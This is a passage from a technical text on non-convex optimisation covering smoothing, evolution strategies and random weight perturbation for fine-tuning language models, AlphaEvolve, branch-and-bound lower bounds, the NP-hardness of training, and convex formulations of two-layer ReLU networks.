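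The method works if the first minimum is easy to find and each later global minimum has the previous one in its basin. A narrow, deep valley can break the second condition. Consider

h(x) = x²/10 − 2exp(−50(x − 3)²),

a wide bowl with a narrow hole near x = 3. The global minimum is in the hole, where the value is about −1.10, and there is a spurious minimum at x = 0 with value 0. Blurring with s = 1 makes the hole ten times wider and reduces its depth from 2 to 0.2. This is too shallow to create a minimum on the side of the bowl, so the only minimum of the blurred function is at x ≈ 0.04. As the blur shrinks, the hole reappears, but the search is already in the other valley and ends at 0.

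Smoothing has the same weakness on Lennard-Jones clusters. Wales and Doye report that one smoothing method found the 38-atom truncated octahedron, but that others had difficulty with clusters of 8 and 9 atoms, which have only 8 and 21 local minima. One proposal was to increase the range of the force between atoms. This removes many local minima, but it can also change which arrangement has the lowest energy.

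Smoothing can also be combined with noise. Raginsky and colleagues suggest running Langevin dynamics on a smoothed objective, defined as −T times the logarithm of the average of exp(−f/T) over nearby points, restricted to a ball of fixed radius. Their bound on 1/λ for this objective no longer depends on the number of parameters, although it is still exponential in 1/T. Low values in a very narrow valley contribute less to the average, so the smoothed objective can have its minimum in a different place from f.

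Annealing also struggles with narrow valleys when there are many parameters. In one dimension, a Langevin run on h at T = 0.2 spends about 89% of its time in the hole. With ten parameters and a hole that is equally narrow in every direction, the share is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. In the long run, the ten-parameter run spends most of its time in the hole only below T ≈ 0.03, where exp(B/T) for the barrier of 0.71 is already about 4 billion. The blurred objective is also hard to compute exactly in high dimensions, so practical methods estimate it from random samples around the current point.

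## Searching with populations and random perturbations

Random samples around the current point can estimate both a smoothed objective and its slope. *Evolution strategies* (ES) use the estimated slope to search without differentiating the objective, so they can optimise objectives that have no useful gradient, such as the number of questions a model answers correctly.

### One step of an evolution strategy

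Each step starts from the current point x, the *parent*, and has three stages:

1. Draw N vectors ε₁, …, ε_N of independent standard normal numbers and form the *offspring* x + σεᵢ, where σ sets the size of the perturbations.
2. Evaluate the objective at every offspring, and subtract the average of these values from each one.
3. Multiply each εᵢ by its offspring's result, average the products, divide by σ, and move the parent in the opposite direction, with step size α.

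The parent therefore moves towards offspring with below-average values and away from the others. Here is one step on the two-valley function x⁴ − 2x² + x, with the parent at the spurious minimum, four offspring and σ = 0.5.

| ε | Offspring | Objective | Objective minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.238 | 0.128 | −0.210 |
| −0.4 | 0.638 | −0.010 | −0.349 |
| 0.3 | 0.988 | −0.011 | −0.350 |
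| 1.1 | 1.388 | 1.246 | 0.908 |

The products average 0.32, and dividing by σ gives 0.64. With α = 0.05, the parent moves left from 0.838 to 0.806. All four offspring are worse than the parent (−0.073), but the worst by far is on the right, so the step goes towards the global minimum. Gradient descent would stay at 0.838, because the slope there is zero.

### Descent on a blurred objective

The number 0.64 estimates a slope, though not the slope of the original function. Let f_σ(x) be the average of f(x + σε) over the random vector ε. If z = x + σε, then z has a normal density centred at x, and f_σ(x) is the integral of f(z) times that density. Only the density depends on x, and its gradient with respect to x is the density itself times (z − x)/σ². Therefore

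∇f_σ(x) = E[f(z)(z − x)]/σ² = E[f(x + σε) ε]/σ.

The third stage computes a sample average of this expression. Subtracting a constant from f doesn't change the estimate's average, because ε averages to zero, but it reduces the noise. Subtracting the offspring's own average also shrinks the estimate, on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/N. On average, ES is gradient descent on a smoothed objective. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same identity. The estimate is rough when there are few offspring. In the example, the true slope of the smoothed function is 2.52.

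ES is a local search on a blurred landscape, and whether it can leave a spurious minimum depends on the blur width σ. On the two-valley function, a blur wider than about 0.29 removes the right-hand valley. With σ = 0.5, ES moves on average toward x = −0.761, and plain gradient descent from there reaches the global minimum. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed function still has a minimum at 0.814, where a run will usually stay. A wide blur can also erase a narrow valley that contains the global minimum, as in graduated optimisation.

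When a model has many parameters, offspring can land far from their parent while moving very little in any one direction. With σ = 0.001 and 7 billion parameters, a typical offspring is about 84 units from its parent, because the small changes to each parameter add up. Along any one fixed direction, however, it has moved only about 0.001. If a better minimum lies 1 unit away in a particular direction, the perturbations will not reach it.

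### CMA-ES and black-box benchmarks

Plain ES perturbs every parameter by the same amount, which is inefficient when the objective is much steeper in some directions than in others. *Covariance matrix adaptation* (CMA-ES), which Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier developed in the late 1990s and 2001, learns the shape of the perturbations as it goes:

1. It samples a population from a normal distribution with mean m and covariance σ²C.
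2. It ranks the samples and moves m to a weighted average of the better half.
3. It stretches C along directions in which recent successful steps lay.
4. It raises σ if successive moves of m point the same way, and lowers it if they cancel out.

CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the sampled points by objective value, so replacing the objective by its cube or its exponential does not change the search. On a convex quadratic, the covariance matrix C comes to resemble the inverse of the Hessian up to scale, so the method gains curvature information without computing derivatives.

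The standard test for such *black-box* methods, which use only objective values, is a set of 24 noiseless functions, several with many local minima. In 2009 Hansen tested a version of CMA-ES that restarts repeatedly, sometimes with larger populations and sometimes with small ones. With up to a million evaluations per parameter, it solved 23 of the functions when they had 10 parameters, 22 when they had 20, and 20 when they had 40. In a comparison of 31 algorithms on the same functions, the best choice depended strongly on the number of evaluations allowed, and CMA-ES variants were among the best when that number was large.

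These results are for small problems. The covariance matrix C has about n²/2 distinct entries for n parameters, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) mentions two earlier uses of CMA-ES on language models, one adjusting 325 parameters and the other at most 1,600.

### What no free lunch implies

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all search methods that never evaluate a point twice perform equally well on average over all functions from a finite set of points to a finite set of values. This result is called the *no-free-lunch theorem* for optimisation.

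There are 16 functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of four points. Whichever points a method has already evaluated, exactly half of the functions that fit the results have a 0 at any given new point. Any method that never repeats a point therefore finds a 0 within two evaluations on 12 of the 16 functions.

The theorem rules out a method that is best on every objective, but methods can still differ on the objectives people want to minimise, because nearly all the functions in the average have no pattern. On a line of 100 points with ten possible values, only about one function in 10⁵³ never changes by more than one level between neighbours. The result also holds for smaller sets of functions, but only if every rearrangement of a function's values is as likely as the original. Smooth objectives do not form such a set, because shuffling the values of a function like the two-valley one along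 its axis would destroy its smoothness. Descent and CMA-ES can therefore beat random search on smooth objectives without contradicting the theorem.

### Language models with billions of parameters

Until recently, ES seemed impractical for large networks. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more for models with at most a few million parameters. Qiu and colleagues applied it to every parameter of language models with up to 14 billion parameters, usually with a population of only 30 and σ = 0.001.

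The main test was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. At each step, ES rescaled the offspring's scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ES was compared with *reinforcement learning* (RL), the usual way to train a model on a score, which uses gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely. ES used the same settings for every model, whereas the settings for each RL baseline were tuned separately.

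| Model | Before training | Best RL method | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

In the first version of the paper, the best RL result for Qwen-2.5-3B was 32.5%. The current version adds stronger baselines, which narrow the gap from 28 points to 17.

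Countdown seems to suit ES unusually well. On standard mathematics benchmarks, Qiu and colleagues found ES competitive with RL but not clearly ahead. With equal computation, Ba and colleagues found that GRPO, a common RL method, raised the accuracy of a single answer more than ES did. ES did better when a question counted as solved if any of 16 or 32 sampled answers was right. In 15 of 18 comparisons, training with GRPO on easier problems left models worse on that measure than they had been before.

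Researchers also disagree about whether evolution strategies erode skills a model already had. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that they do, but Ba and colleagues found those skills largely intact under suitable settings and attribute the earlier result to overfitting on small training sets.

The population can sometimes be smaller still. With two offspring, rescaling always turns the scores into +1 and −1, so a lead from one lucky answer counts as much as a large lead. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that without rescaling, two offspring improved models that otherwise got worse. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining needs large populations, so small populations seem to depend on starting from a trained model.

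### Progress when every offspring is worse

Evolution strategies (ES) can search billions of dimensions using 30 samples. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) compared offspring with their parent throughout training. After an early phase, almost every offspring was worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving, so moving towards better offspring does not seem to explain how ES works. This happened with two 7-billion-parameter language models and with a 60,000-parameter image classifier trained from random weights.

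The objective ½‖x‖² shows how this is possible. Suppose it has 10,000 parameters and the parent is 10 units from the minimum, so the parent's value is 50. With σ = 0.1, the random displacement adds about 0.1² × 10,000/2 = 50 to every offspring's value, so they are all near 100. These values still vary, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and offspring that happened to move slightly towards the minimum tend to have lower ones.

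Averaging 30 perturbations, weighted by rescaled scores, keeps their shared movement towards the minimum and cancels most of the rest. With α = 0.0245, each step moves the parent 0.02 towards the minimum, which lowers the objective by 0.2, and 0.45 sideways, which raises it by 0.1. The objective therefore falls by about 0.1 per step, even though it is 50 higher at every offspring than at the parent.

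For a score that ES tries to raise, Dailey and colleagues derive the expected gain per step as approximately

α‖g‖²/√(‖g‖² + ½σ²tr(Q²) + s²/σ²) − α²tr(Q)/(2N).

Here g is the gradient, Q is the matrix of downward curvatures, tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and s is the size of the erratic jumps in the score between nearby weights. The formula explains two of their observations:

- Small perturbations produced some offspring better than the parent, but training was slower. When σ is small, s²/σ² is large, so the jumps drown out the differences between good and bad directions.
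- The gain per step stopped growing at a population of about 30. A larger N shrinks only the last term, the penalty for sideways movement, and by then it is already small.

Moving along the single best perturbation, scaled down to the length of a normal step, also worked, but less well than averaging.

Dailey and colleagues call this a new paradigm, different from gradient descent. The derivation of the smoothed gradient suggests instead that ES follows a very noisy estimate of the slope and does not need to discover better points, which makes it poor evidence for global search. In the experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, each step moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as along the gradient, and the score still rises, so most directions around a pretrained model must be nearly flat. The effect was strongest when every offspring answered the same 800 questions at every step, and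 weaker with small or changing batches.

### Are good solutions dense around pretrained weights?

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, dropped the repeated steps. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a pretrained model, each with randomly perturbed weights, scores each copy on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50, and answers each new question by majority vote among them. It computes no gradients and never updates the original weights.

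| Model and task | Base model | Best RL method | ES | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Countdown | 10.0% | 35.3% | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.6% | 64.6% | 61.9% | 68.7% |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 71.0% | 85.0% |
| OLMo3-7B-Instruct, code (MBPP) | 65.9% | 70.8% | 72.0% | 75.1% |

All the trained models used about the same amount of training computation. The comparison favours RandOpt at test time, though, because it uses a vote over 50 answers to each question, while the others give one answer. With the same kind of vote, the ES-trained Qwen model reached 61.9% on Countdown, slightly above RandOpt.

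Gan and Isola infer that task-specific solutions are dense around the weights of large pretrained models, in what they call a *thicket*. As evidence, they measured how often a random perturbation left a model at least as accurate as before. From a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 32 billion, the share rose from 0% to 64% on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and from 8% to 60% on Countdown. But a perturbation with no systematic effect would match or beat the original about half the time, so these figures alone show mainly that large models tolerate random changes. The share of perturbations that improved accuracy by a fixed margin also rose with size, which is stronger evidence.

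Most of the perturbations that improved performance on some tasks hurt it on others. This fits with the pretrained weights being near a minimum of the pretraining loss. That loss averages over many kinds of text, so a point near its minimum can still be on a slope of the loss for any single task.

Scores from 200 examples are noisy. Among 5,000 equally good models with 80% accuracy and independent errors, the best would score about 10 points too high by luck, which helps explain why keeping only the top model worked much less well than voting. Many of the accuracy gains were superficial. On GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, 19.0 points of the final accuracy came from questions that the base model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points from questions it had got wrong.

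RandOpt also fails without good pretraining. From random weights, its accuracy stayed near zero at every model size, and it did not help a small GPT-2 model. Gan and Isola found the same dependence in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, random perturbations found good fits to straight lines. With no pretraining they found none, and after pretraining on lines alone the network already predicted almost perfectly before any perturbation.

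### Perturbing only the output scores

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then tested whether they depend on changing the weights. A language model assigns a score to every possible next token and, in their tests, outputs the token with the highest score. They left the weights unchanged and added a random number to each token's score. Each version of the model had its own set of random numbers, which stayed the same for every step and every question. Selection and voting worked as before.

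The table gives their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, with 50 votes per question. For the last column, they sampled 50 answers at random from the unmodified model, with no selection.

| Task | Base model | Weights perturbed (5,000 tried) | Scores perturbed (1,000 tried) | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
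| MATH-500 | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Code (MBPP) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

With only 1,000 weight perturbations, MATH-500 accuracy was 74.7%. When both methods tried 5,000 perturbations, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method did better on three of the other six. Perturbing a single block of the network's layers also recovered much of the gain.

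Dufour and colleagues propose that perturbations produce varied answers, selection removes unreliable versions, and voting combines the answers of those that remain. On strong models, sampling and voting alone perform nearly as well as perturbing the weights. Selection matters more on weak models. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at 34.3% with sampling and voting, compared with 37.4% for perturbed weights. Dufour and colleagues also approximated the effect of a weight perturbation by a linear change in the output scores. At the usual perturbation size, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the top-scoring token.

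These results show that RandOpt's accuracy alone does not support a claim about geometry, since a single point in weight space can reach the same accuracy. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that this does not rule out good solutions in the neighbourhood, and their language experiments only cover models of up to 7 billion parameters. Gan and Isola's direct counts of improving perturbations remain valid measurements. Gan and Isola's paper contains no reply, although Dufour and colleagues thank Isola for feedback.

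Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation that fits both sets of results. They trained an adapter that adds one fixed vector to each layer's output, whatever the input. Across 18 models and 17 tasks, it reached an average accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 62.0% for the base models and 74.5% for a standard adapter with about a hundred times as many parameters. If a pretrained model needs only a constant shift to do a task well, a random perturbation of its weights or outputs has a fair chance of providing part of that shift. In that case, the region around the pretrained weights is easy to search because the difficult optimisation happened during pretraining, so success there is little evidence that random perturbations can find global minima from a random start.

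### Descent inside a wider search

Populations can also search over training settings, such as the step size, while gradient descent updates the parameters. *Population-based training* runs many training runs side by side, replaces weak ones with copies of better ones, and randomly alters their settings. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this to the final stage of training language models. With 16 runs instead of 8, the best test accuracy on a set of puzzles rose from 79.36% to 80.96%. Part of this gain may come from luck, because the figure is the highest single evaluation of any run and a larger population has more evaluations.

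A population can also consist of programs. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, language models generate changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the better programs go into later prompts. DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch used a similar loop to evolve short functions.

One of AlphaEvolve's best-known results came from a search that used gradient descent. Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 49 multiplications of numbers. Finding a method with R multiplications amounts to writing a fixed 16 × 16 × 16 array as a sum of R terms, each built from three vectors. The squared error is a non-convex objective much like those of the matrix factorisations described earlier, but with three factors. Only an error of exactly zero gives a valid method, so reaching a spurious minimum does not help.

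AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that minimised this error with Adam from random starting values, then rewrote the program's starting values, loss and optimiser. The evaluator scored each version by the smallest R it reached and the share of random starts that reached it, which is the success probability p in the restart formula. The final program found a method for multiplying complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The objective still has its spurious minima and each run is still a local descent, but the outer search raised p enough to make restarts practical.

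Later work makes this division of labour explicit. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025. In one mode, the programs it evolves are search methods. Each has a fixed time to improve on the best construction so far, so one slow call to a language model can lead to millions of fast evaluations. ShinkaEvolve, which Sakana AI released the same year, needed about 150 program evaluations to find a record packing of 26 circles in a square, where the aim is to maximise the sum of the radii. The program it found places the circles in a spiral, refines the layout with a gradient-based method and uses simulated annealing to escape spurious minima.

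DeepMind reported that on more than 50 open problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Automatic scoring makes such records easy to confirm, but it doesn't show whether a better result is possible. The 48-multiplication method, for instance, is exactly correct, but that doesn't rule out a method with 47.

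## Proving that a solution is the global minimum

Restarts, annealing, basin-hopping and evolution strategies all return the best point they found, but they don't prove that no better one exists. Such a proof needs a *lower bound*, a number that the objective provably never goes below in a given region. If the regions together cover the whole space and no region's bound is lower than the best value found, that value is the global minimum.

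If a network fits its training data exactly, its loss reaches the lower bound of zero, which proves that the solution is a global minimum. With weight decay, or with a network too small to fit the data, the lowest possible loss is unknown, so a lower bound has to be computed.

### Branch and bound on the two-valley function

*Branch and bound* splits the search region into pieces and computes a lower bound for each. It discards every piece whose bound is above the best value found so far, splits the others and repeats.

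Suppose gradient descent on f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + x has reached the value −2.056 at x = −1.107, and we want to know whether f is lower anywhere on [0, 2]. On any subinterval [l, u] of [0, 2], x⁴ is at least l⁴, −2x² is at least −2u², and x is at least l, so f is at least l⁴ − 2u² + l.

| Piece | Lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | −8 | Split |
| [0, 1] | −2 | Discard |
| [1, 2] | −6 | Split |
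| [1, 1.5] | −2.5 | Split |
| [1, 1.25] | −1.125 | Discard |
| [1.25, 1.5] | −0.81 | Discard |
| [1.5, 2] | −1.44 | Discard |

Seven short calculations prove that the solution is the global minimum over the whole interval, which no number of samples could do. The proof depends on descent having already found a good value. If the best value so far were −0.073, from the spurious minimum, the method could not discard any of these pieces without splitting them further.

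The rest of the line takes three more steps. Above 2 the function is positive. Between −0.6 and 0 the same kind of bound shows that it is at least −1.32. Below −0.6 the second derivative is positive, so the function is convex there and its lowest point is the stationary point at −1.107. This completes the proof that the global minimum is at −1.107. The convexity step saves a lot of work, because term-by-term bounds are least effective near the minimum, where proving the value to within 0.01 would take intervals about 0.002 wide.

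### Tighter bounds

The term-by-term bound is loose because it takes x⁴ at the left end of the piece and −2x² at the right end, as if x could be in both places. Straight lines avoid this. On [0, 2], −2x² never falls below the line −4x, and x⁴ never falls below its tangent at x ≈ 0.909, which is 3x − 2.044. Adding the remaining x gives

f(x) ≥ −4x + 3x − 2.044 + x = −2.044.

This is above −2.056, so a single bound rules out the whole interval.

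The program α,β-CROWN, built to prove properties of neural networks, applies the same idea to large formulas. It encloses each operation between two straight lines and carries the lines through the network to get one linear function that lies below the objective on a whole box. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use this for optimisation. Gradient descent inside each box finds good values, the linear bounds are used to discard boxes, and a graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out, the best value found is above the global minimum by at most the difference between that value and the lowest remaining bound.

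### Why the number of boxes explodes

Halving the range of each of D parameters produces 2ᴰ boxes, about 1,000 for 10 parameters and 10³⁰ for 100. Branch and bound discards many boxes before splitting them in every direction, but the exponential growth can be unavoidable.

Suppose an objective on a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 is flat except, possibly, for one smooth hole 0.1 wide in each direction. The hole could be in any of 10ᴰ non-overlapping places, and each evaluation of the objective and its gradient can check only one of them. A method that uses only these evaluations therefore needs at least 10ᴰ of them to prove that there is no hole.

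A method that can use the objective's formula may do far better. The sum of D two-valley functions has 2ᴰ local minima, but each term depends on a different variable, so it is enough to repeat the one-variable proof for each term. A neural network's loss does not separate this way because the weights interact.

### The hardness of exact training

Even though the formula for a training loss is known, an algorithm is unlikely to find the global minimum quickly in the worst case, because the problem can be *NP-hard*. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

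Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training is NP-hard even with two-dimensional inputs. The problem is to decide whether a network with one output and one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons with biases can fit n data points exactly. The proof turns a logic puzzle into a training set. Four ReLU neurons can form a long ridge with a flat top, and carefully placed data points restrict the ridge to a few angles. Each angle corresponds to a choice in the puzzle, and the network can fit all the data only if the puzzle has a solution.

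The scope of the result matters:

- It concerns networks with fewer hidden neurons than data points. With at least as many neurons as points, a network can always fit the data exactly, unless two identical inputs have different targets.
- It also rules out polynomial-time algorithms that guarantee a loss within any fixed factor of the lowest, because any multiple of zero is zero. Froese and Hertrich left open whether it is hard to come within a fixed amount of the lowest loss.
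- It holds for any larger number of inputs as well, since extra inputs can simply be zero.

An exact algorithm by Arora and colleagues tries every way the neurons can divide up the data. Its running time grows roughly as 2ᵏnᵈᵏ for k neurons, n data points and d inputs, or about 10⁴³ for ten neurons, 100 points and two inputs.

With more outputs, the problem may be harder still. The class *∃ℝ* (the existential theory of the reals) contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It includes all of NP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) showed in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* that training is among the hardest problems in this class. Their proof uses a specially designed network with missing connections and no non-linearity. A fully connected version would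 be easy to train, since it reduces to matrix factorisation.

*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) removed that weakness by proving the result for ordinary fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. It also proved that some training sets with rational data can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights, which cannot be written in finitely many digits. With one output, the problem is in NP.

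### Why hardness does not predict ordinary training

Hardness theorems show that no fast algorithm works on every training set, unless widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong. The training sets in these proofs encode puzzles, and nothing suggests that photographs or text do. The theorems also concern finding an exact optimum, while training in practice stops at a low loss and uses numbers with 32 bits or fewer. Abrahamsen and colleagues list these limits and call their result an indication of practical difficulty, "not an ultimate truth".

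They also suggest that ∃ℝ-completeness explains why people train networks with gradients instead of the powerful solvers available for NP problems. This can only be part of the explanation, because people also use gradients for networks with one output, where training is in NP.

The art gallery problem, which asks how many guards are needed to watch a whole gallery, is also ∃ℝ-complete, yet Bertschinger and colleagues note that custom heuristics solve it well in practice. Conversely, descent can fail on a training set that looks easy, as the spurious minima in teacher-student networks showed. Predicting how descent will perform on a given problem therefore requires studying that problem.

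### A convex version of two-layer training

For one kind of network, the training problem has an exact convex equivalent, as Pilanci and Ergen (2020) proved in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and the objective includes weight decay:

½‖Σⱼ αⱼ(Xuⱼ)₊ − y‖² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²).

The rows of X are the n training inputs, y holds the targets, uⱼ and αⱼ are the input and output weights of neuron j, (·)₊ applies the ReLU to each entry, and β is the weight decay strength. The objective is non-convex because it multiplies αⱼ by uⱼ and because the ReLU switches on and off. Three steps remove both sources of non-convexity.

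1. **Fix the pattern.** Each neuron is on for some training examples and off for the rest. As long as this pattern stays the same, the neuron's output is linear in its input weights and equals DXu, where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example that switches the neuron on and a 0 for the others. Only a finite number P of patterns is possible.
2. **Merge the two layers.** Doubling u and halving α does not change the output. The weight decay is lowest when the two have equal size, and it then equals β|α|‖u‖. A single vector v = |α|u therefore describes the neuron, with a penalty of β‖v‖, which is convex.
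3. **Merge the neurons.** Two neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of α can become one neuron whose vector is the sum of theirs. The penalty does not rise, because a sum of vectors is never longer than their combined lengths.

One vector vᵢ per pattern for positive output weights and one vector wᵢ for negative ones are therefore enough. The problem becomes to minimise

½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖),

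subject to linear inequalities that keep each vector consistent with its pattern. This problem is convex, so all its local minima are global. Each non-zero vector in the solution converts back into one neuron. The equivalence holds if the network has at least as many neurons as the solution has non-zero vectors, and some solution always has at most n + 1.

The difficulty is now the number of variables, which is 2dP for d inputs. For data in general position, P is 2 times the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n − 1, k) for k from 0 to d − 1. The table gives the figures for 100 training examples.

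| Inputs (a bias counts as one) | Patterns | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 800 |
| 3 | 9,902 | 59,412 |
| 5 | 7.9 million | 79 million |
| 10 | 3.8 × 10¹² | 7.7 × 10¹³ |

For a fixed number of inputs, the size grows only polynomially with the number of examples. Froese and Hertrich explain why this is consistent with the NP-hardness result for two inputs, which corresponds to the second row because those networks have biases. The convex version needs weight decay and may need about as many neurons as there are examples, whereas their proof concerns narrower networks. Limiting the number of non-zero vectors would make the problem non-convex again.

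### Checking stochastic gradient descent against the optimum

The convex problem also supplies lower bounds. Take any vector z, with one entry per training example, that satisfies |z·(Xu)₊| ≤ β for every u of length 1. Then no network of any width has an objective below

½‖y‖² − ½‖y − z‖².

With a single example, x = 1 and y = 2, and β = 1, the condition becomes |z| ≤ 1, and z = 1 gives a lower bound of 1.5. A neuron with u = α = 1 reaches this bound, so it is a global minimum. If a run starts with u below zero, the neuron is off, so weight decay shrinks both weights towards zero and the objective settles at 2. Comparing this value with the bound shows that the run ended 0.5 above the global minimum, which its gradients would not show. In larger problems, checking the condition on z exactly means going through all the activation patterns, so a full certificate becomes impractical as the number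 of inputs grows.

Pilanci and Ergen first compared the two approaches on five data points on a line, where the convex problem has 40 variables. They ran SGD ten times each with 8, 15 and 50 neurons. With 8 neurons, runs got stuck above the optimum, and more runs reached it at each larger width.

*Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci, 2022) reports a larger test. A random network with 100 hidden neurons labelled the data, so a perfect fit was possible. Four of ten SGD runs ended at stationary points above the optimum, while every run of the convex solver reached perfect training accuracy. The convex problem used only 100 random activation patterns plus all those that SGD had visited, so it could represent every network that SGD found. This is fair evidence that SGD got stuck, but some of the solver's patterns came from the SGD runs.

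They then compared methods on 438 problems, which paired 73 small data sets with six strengths of weight decay. For Adam and SGD, they used the best of seven step sizes and three random seeds. The convex solver for ReLU networks solved 25% more problems than the best alternative and was faster. A problem counted as solved if the objective was no more than twice the lowest that any method found, which is a loose standard and does not certify a global minimum.

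Lower training objectives did not produce clearly better networks. For a simplified network, in which fixed vectors determine when each neuron is on, the convex solver had a test accuracy of 97.6% on MNIST, compared with 97.2% to 98.0% for three gradient methods. On CIFAR-10 it had 56.4%, compared with 50.1% to 54.3%.

### Sampling the patterns

Practical convex solvers draw a few random vectors u and keep only the patterns these produce. The solution is still a network that one could build, but its objective may be higher than the true minimum, so it no longer comes with a proof that it is the global minimum.

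Kim and Pilanci (2024) answered this for random data in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*. If the inputs are Gaussian and the number of examples, n, grows in proportion to the number of inputs, the sampled problem's optimum is with high probability within a factor of C√(log 2n) of the true one, for some constant C. An algorithm can find the sampled optimum in polynomial time. √(log 2n) is about 2.5 for 300 examples and 3.8 for a million, but C is unspecified, so the result limits how fast the factor grows with n without giving a tight bound for any given problem.

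The experiment needed far fewer sampled patterns than the theory requires. With 300 examples and 10 inputs, the full convex problem has about 30¹⁰ (6 × 10¹⁴) variables, but about 30 sampled patterns gave a good objective. The theorem's formula would require a width of about 140,000 for a 1% failure probability.

They also proved that a gradient method which converges to a stationary point ends within the same factor of the optimum, if fewer than half of the neurons' initial patterns change during training and the changes are random. Their measurements on random data and MNIST supported the assumption that fewer than half change under gradient descent. This gives some reason to expect decent solutions from gradient descent on wide networks. The result is still consistent with the spurious minima that Mishkin and colleagues observed, because the objective at a stationary point can be two or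 three times the global minimum and still satisfy the guarantee.

### Optimising over a network's inputs

Exact solvers play a larger role after training, when the weights are fixed and the task is to find the *input* that gives the lowest or highest output. Engineers face this problem when they use a network in place of a slow simulation, such as one of a chemical plant, and want to find the best operating conditions. There may be only two or three unknowns, but the network's kinks still make the objective non-convex.

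The usual exact method gives each ReLU neuron a variable δ that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). Once δ is fixed for every neuron, the problem is a linear program, which is easy to solve. A solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a lower bound on the minimum, and then branches on individual neurons. The bound is tighter when the solver has a narrower range for each neuron's input. For example, a ReLU with input 0 has a true output of 0, but the relaxed problem allows outputs up to 0.5 if the input range is −1 to 1, and up to 5 if it is −10 to 10.

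Lastrucci, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning for Efficient Deterministic Global Optimization over Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how far this method scales. They trained networks to imitate a function of two variables with several local minima, then used the solvers Gurobi and HiGHS to find each network's global minimum, with a two-hour limit. The solvers finished within the limit on networks with about 10,000 parameters. From 50,000 parameters upwards, they increasingly ran out of time on unpruned networks, even though there were only two inputs.

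Evaluating such a network on a fine grid would take seconds and probably find the minimum, but proving that no lower value lies between the grid points takes hours.

Removing weights or whole neurons made the solvers 10 to 10,000 times faster, because it left fewer neurons to branch on and narrowed the ranges. With the best technique, removing 60% of the neurons from networks with 200,000 parameters made them solvable. The resulting proof applies only to the pruned network, not to the original network or the function that both approximate.

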